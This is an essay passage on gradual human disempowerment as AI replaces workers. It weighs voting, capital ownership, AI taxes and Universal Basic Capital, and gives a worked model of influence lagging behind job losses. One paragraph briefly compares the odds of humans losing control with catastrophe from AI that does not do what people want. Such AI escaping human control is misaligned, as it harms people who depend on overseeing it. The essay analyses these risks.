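People also have influence through voting. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds to the worry about gradual disempowerment by arguing that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

Retired people are the best evidence that people can have political influence without jobs. Vlandas, in *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia*, argues that they strongly influence policy because they vote more than any other age group. In the UK, governments protected pensions during two decades of disappointing growth while investing too little in education and families. Harvard Gazette's *Why we need to break the grip of ‘oldigarchy’* (2026) makes a related point about the United States, where older people's votes and wealth may matter more than politicians' ages.

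Retired people show that votes can protect a large group that doesn't work. But they have usually worked for decades, many have homes and savings, and their pensions depend heavily on taxes from people who still work. Working-age Americans without jobs can vote too, yet Autor and Thompson describe how lawmakers treat them as less deserving and put punitive restrictions on them. The two fear that a democracy in which most citizens looked like claimants might not last. No democracy has tested whether votes can protect a majority that doesn't work.

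It's also hard to predict how displaced workers would vote. Under standard theories, they would support left-wing parties that promise redistribution. *What is Work For?* (2026) cites research from 2019 and 2020 in which welfare payments failed to stop workers displaced by technology from drifting towards populists. These workers still had political influence, but they didn't necessarily use it to replace their lost income.

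Ownership is also a source of influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the people who own capital. If AI systems do earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. Humans as a whole would therefore stay rich.

Humans as a group can receive all of an economy's income both before and after AI replaces workers, even if most people lose theirs. Workers now receive roughly 60% of the value that industrialised economies produce. At that share, 100 equally paid people who produce $10 million a year earn $60,000 each in wages. If ten of them own all the machines, those ten also share the other $4 million, while the other 90 have only their wages. If AI then does all the work and output stays the same, the ten owners get $1 million each and the other 90 get nothing.

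A 50% tax, shared equally, would give everyone $50,000 a year. But 90 people would then depend on the government continuing to collect it, probably against the wishes of the ten richest. Autor and Thompson therefore prefer to give everyone a stake in productive assets from birth, which they call Universal Basic Capital. Owners would receive dividends without having to win the argument for redistribution every year.

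*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence but denies that everyone would, because the leaders of a few governments and AI companies would have both the power and a strong reason to protect themselves. It puts the chance that all humans lose control, even though AI reliably does what people want, at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or of a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want. People outside the small group of leaders would lose influence either way, so this is only partly reassuring for them.

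### The difference between a cause and a measure

Job loss can cause people to lose influence and still be a poor measure of how much influence they have now, especially when its effect is slow. Drago and Laine themselves expect economic incentives to shape societies in the long run, against the considerable inertia of cultures and institutions.

Suppose people's influence depends entirely on how much the economy needs their work, but adjusts slowly, moving a tenth of the way towards its new level each year. Influence and the need for workers both start at 100, and AI then cuts the need for workers to 40 in a single year.

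| Years after the job losses | Need for workers | People's influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 |
| 1 | 40 | 94 |
| 5 | 40 | 75 |
| 10 | 40 | 61 |
| 30 | 40 | 43 |

Job loss is the only cause of lost influence in this case, yet employment is a misleading measure of influence for decades. In the first year, employment falls by 60%, but people lose only 6% of their influence. Over the next 29 years, their influence falls by more than half while employment stays the same.

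The objection is therefore compatible with the claim that an industry's employment trend is weak evidence about who makes its decisions. The objection is about the whole economy over decades, not one industry at one time. Goldman could lose nearly all its traders without making the US government noticeably less dependent on its citizens. But if 500 industries lost nearly all their workers and those workers found nothing else to do, the objection would fully apply, even if 1,000 people firmly controlled all 500.

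Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money, but this warning sign has a similar limitation. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Drago and Laine would worry if countries came to depend on taxing AI companies as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, which provides about 75% of its revenue. But Norway and the Congo get a similar share of their revenue from resources. The figure would show how little a government needs its people's taxes, which is a reason for concern, but not whether the people had lost influence over the government.

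A direct measure of influence has the opposite weakness, because it describes only the present. People might score well in a survey just after losing the jobs that supported their influence.

### Would there be time to respond?

The main remaining disagreement is about what would happen if jobs disappeared across the economy. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers the problem less urgent than a sudden seizure of power, because people could watch it develop, understand it better and use AI to help fix it. It also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI reliably acted in people's interests, because people make many of those decisions badly.

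*Position* reaches the opposite conclusion about timing. It recommends that governments pass taxes on AI before they depend on AI companies for revenue, because once they do, they may have no reason to share the money.

Slow change could support either side. In the invented example, people still have three quarters of their influence five years after the job losses, which might be enough to pass a tax or give everyone shares in AI companies. But they would have to act while most of their political power still seemed intact, and the job losses might be their clearest warning.
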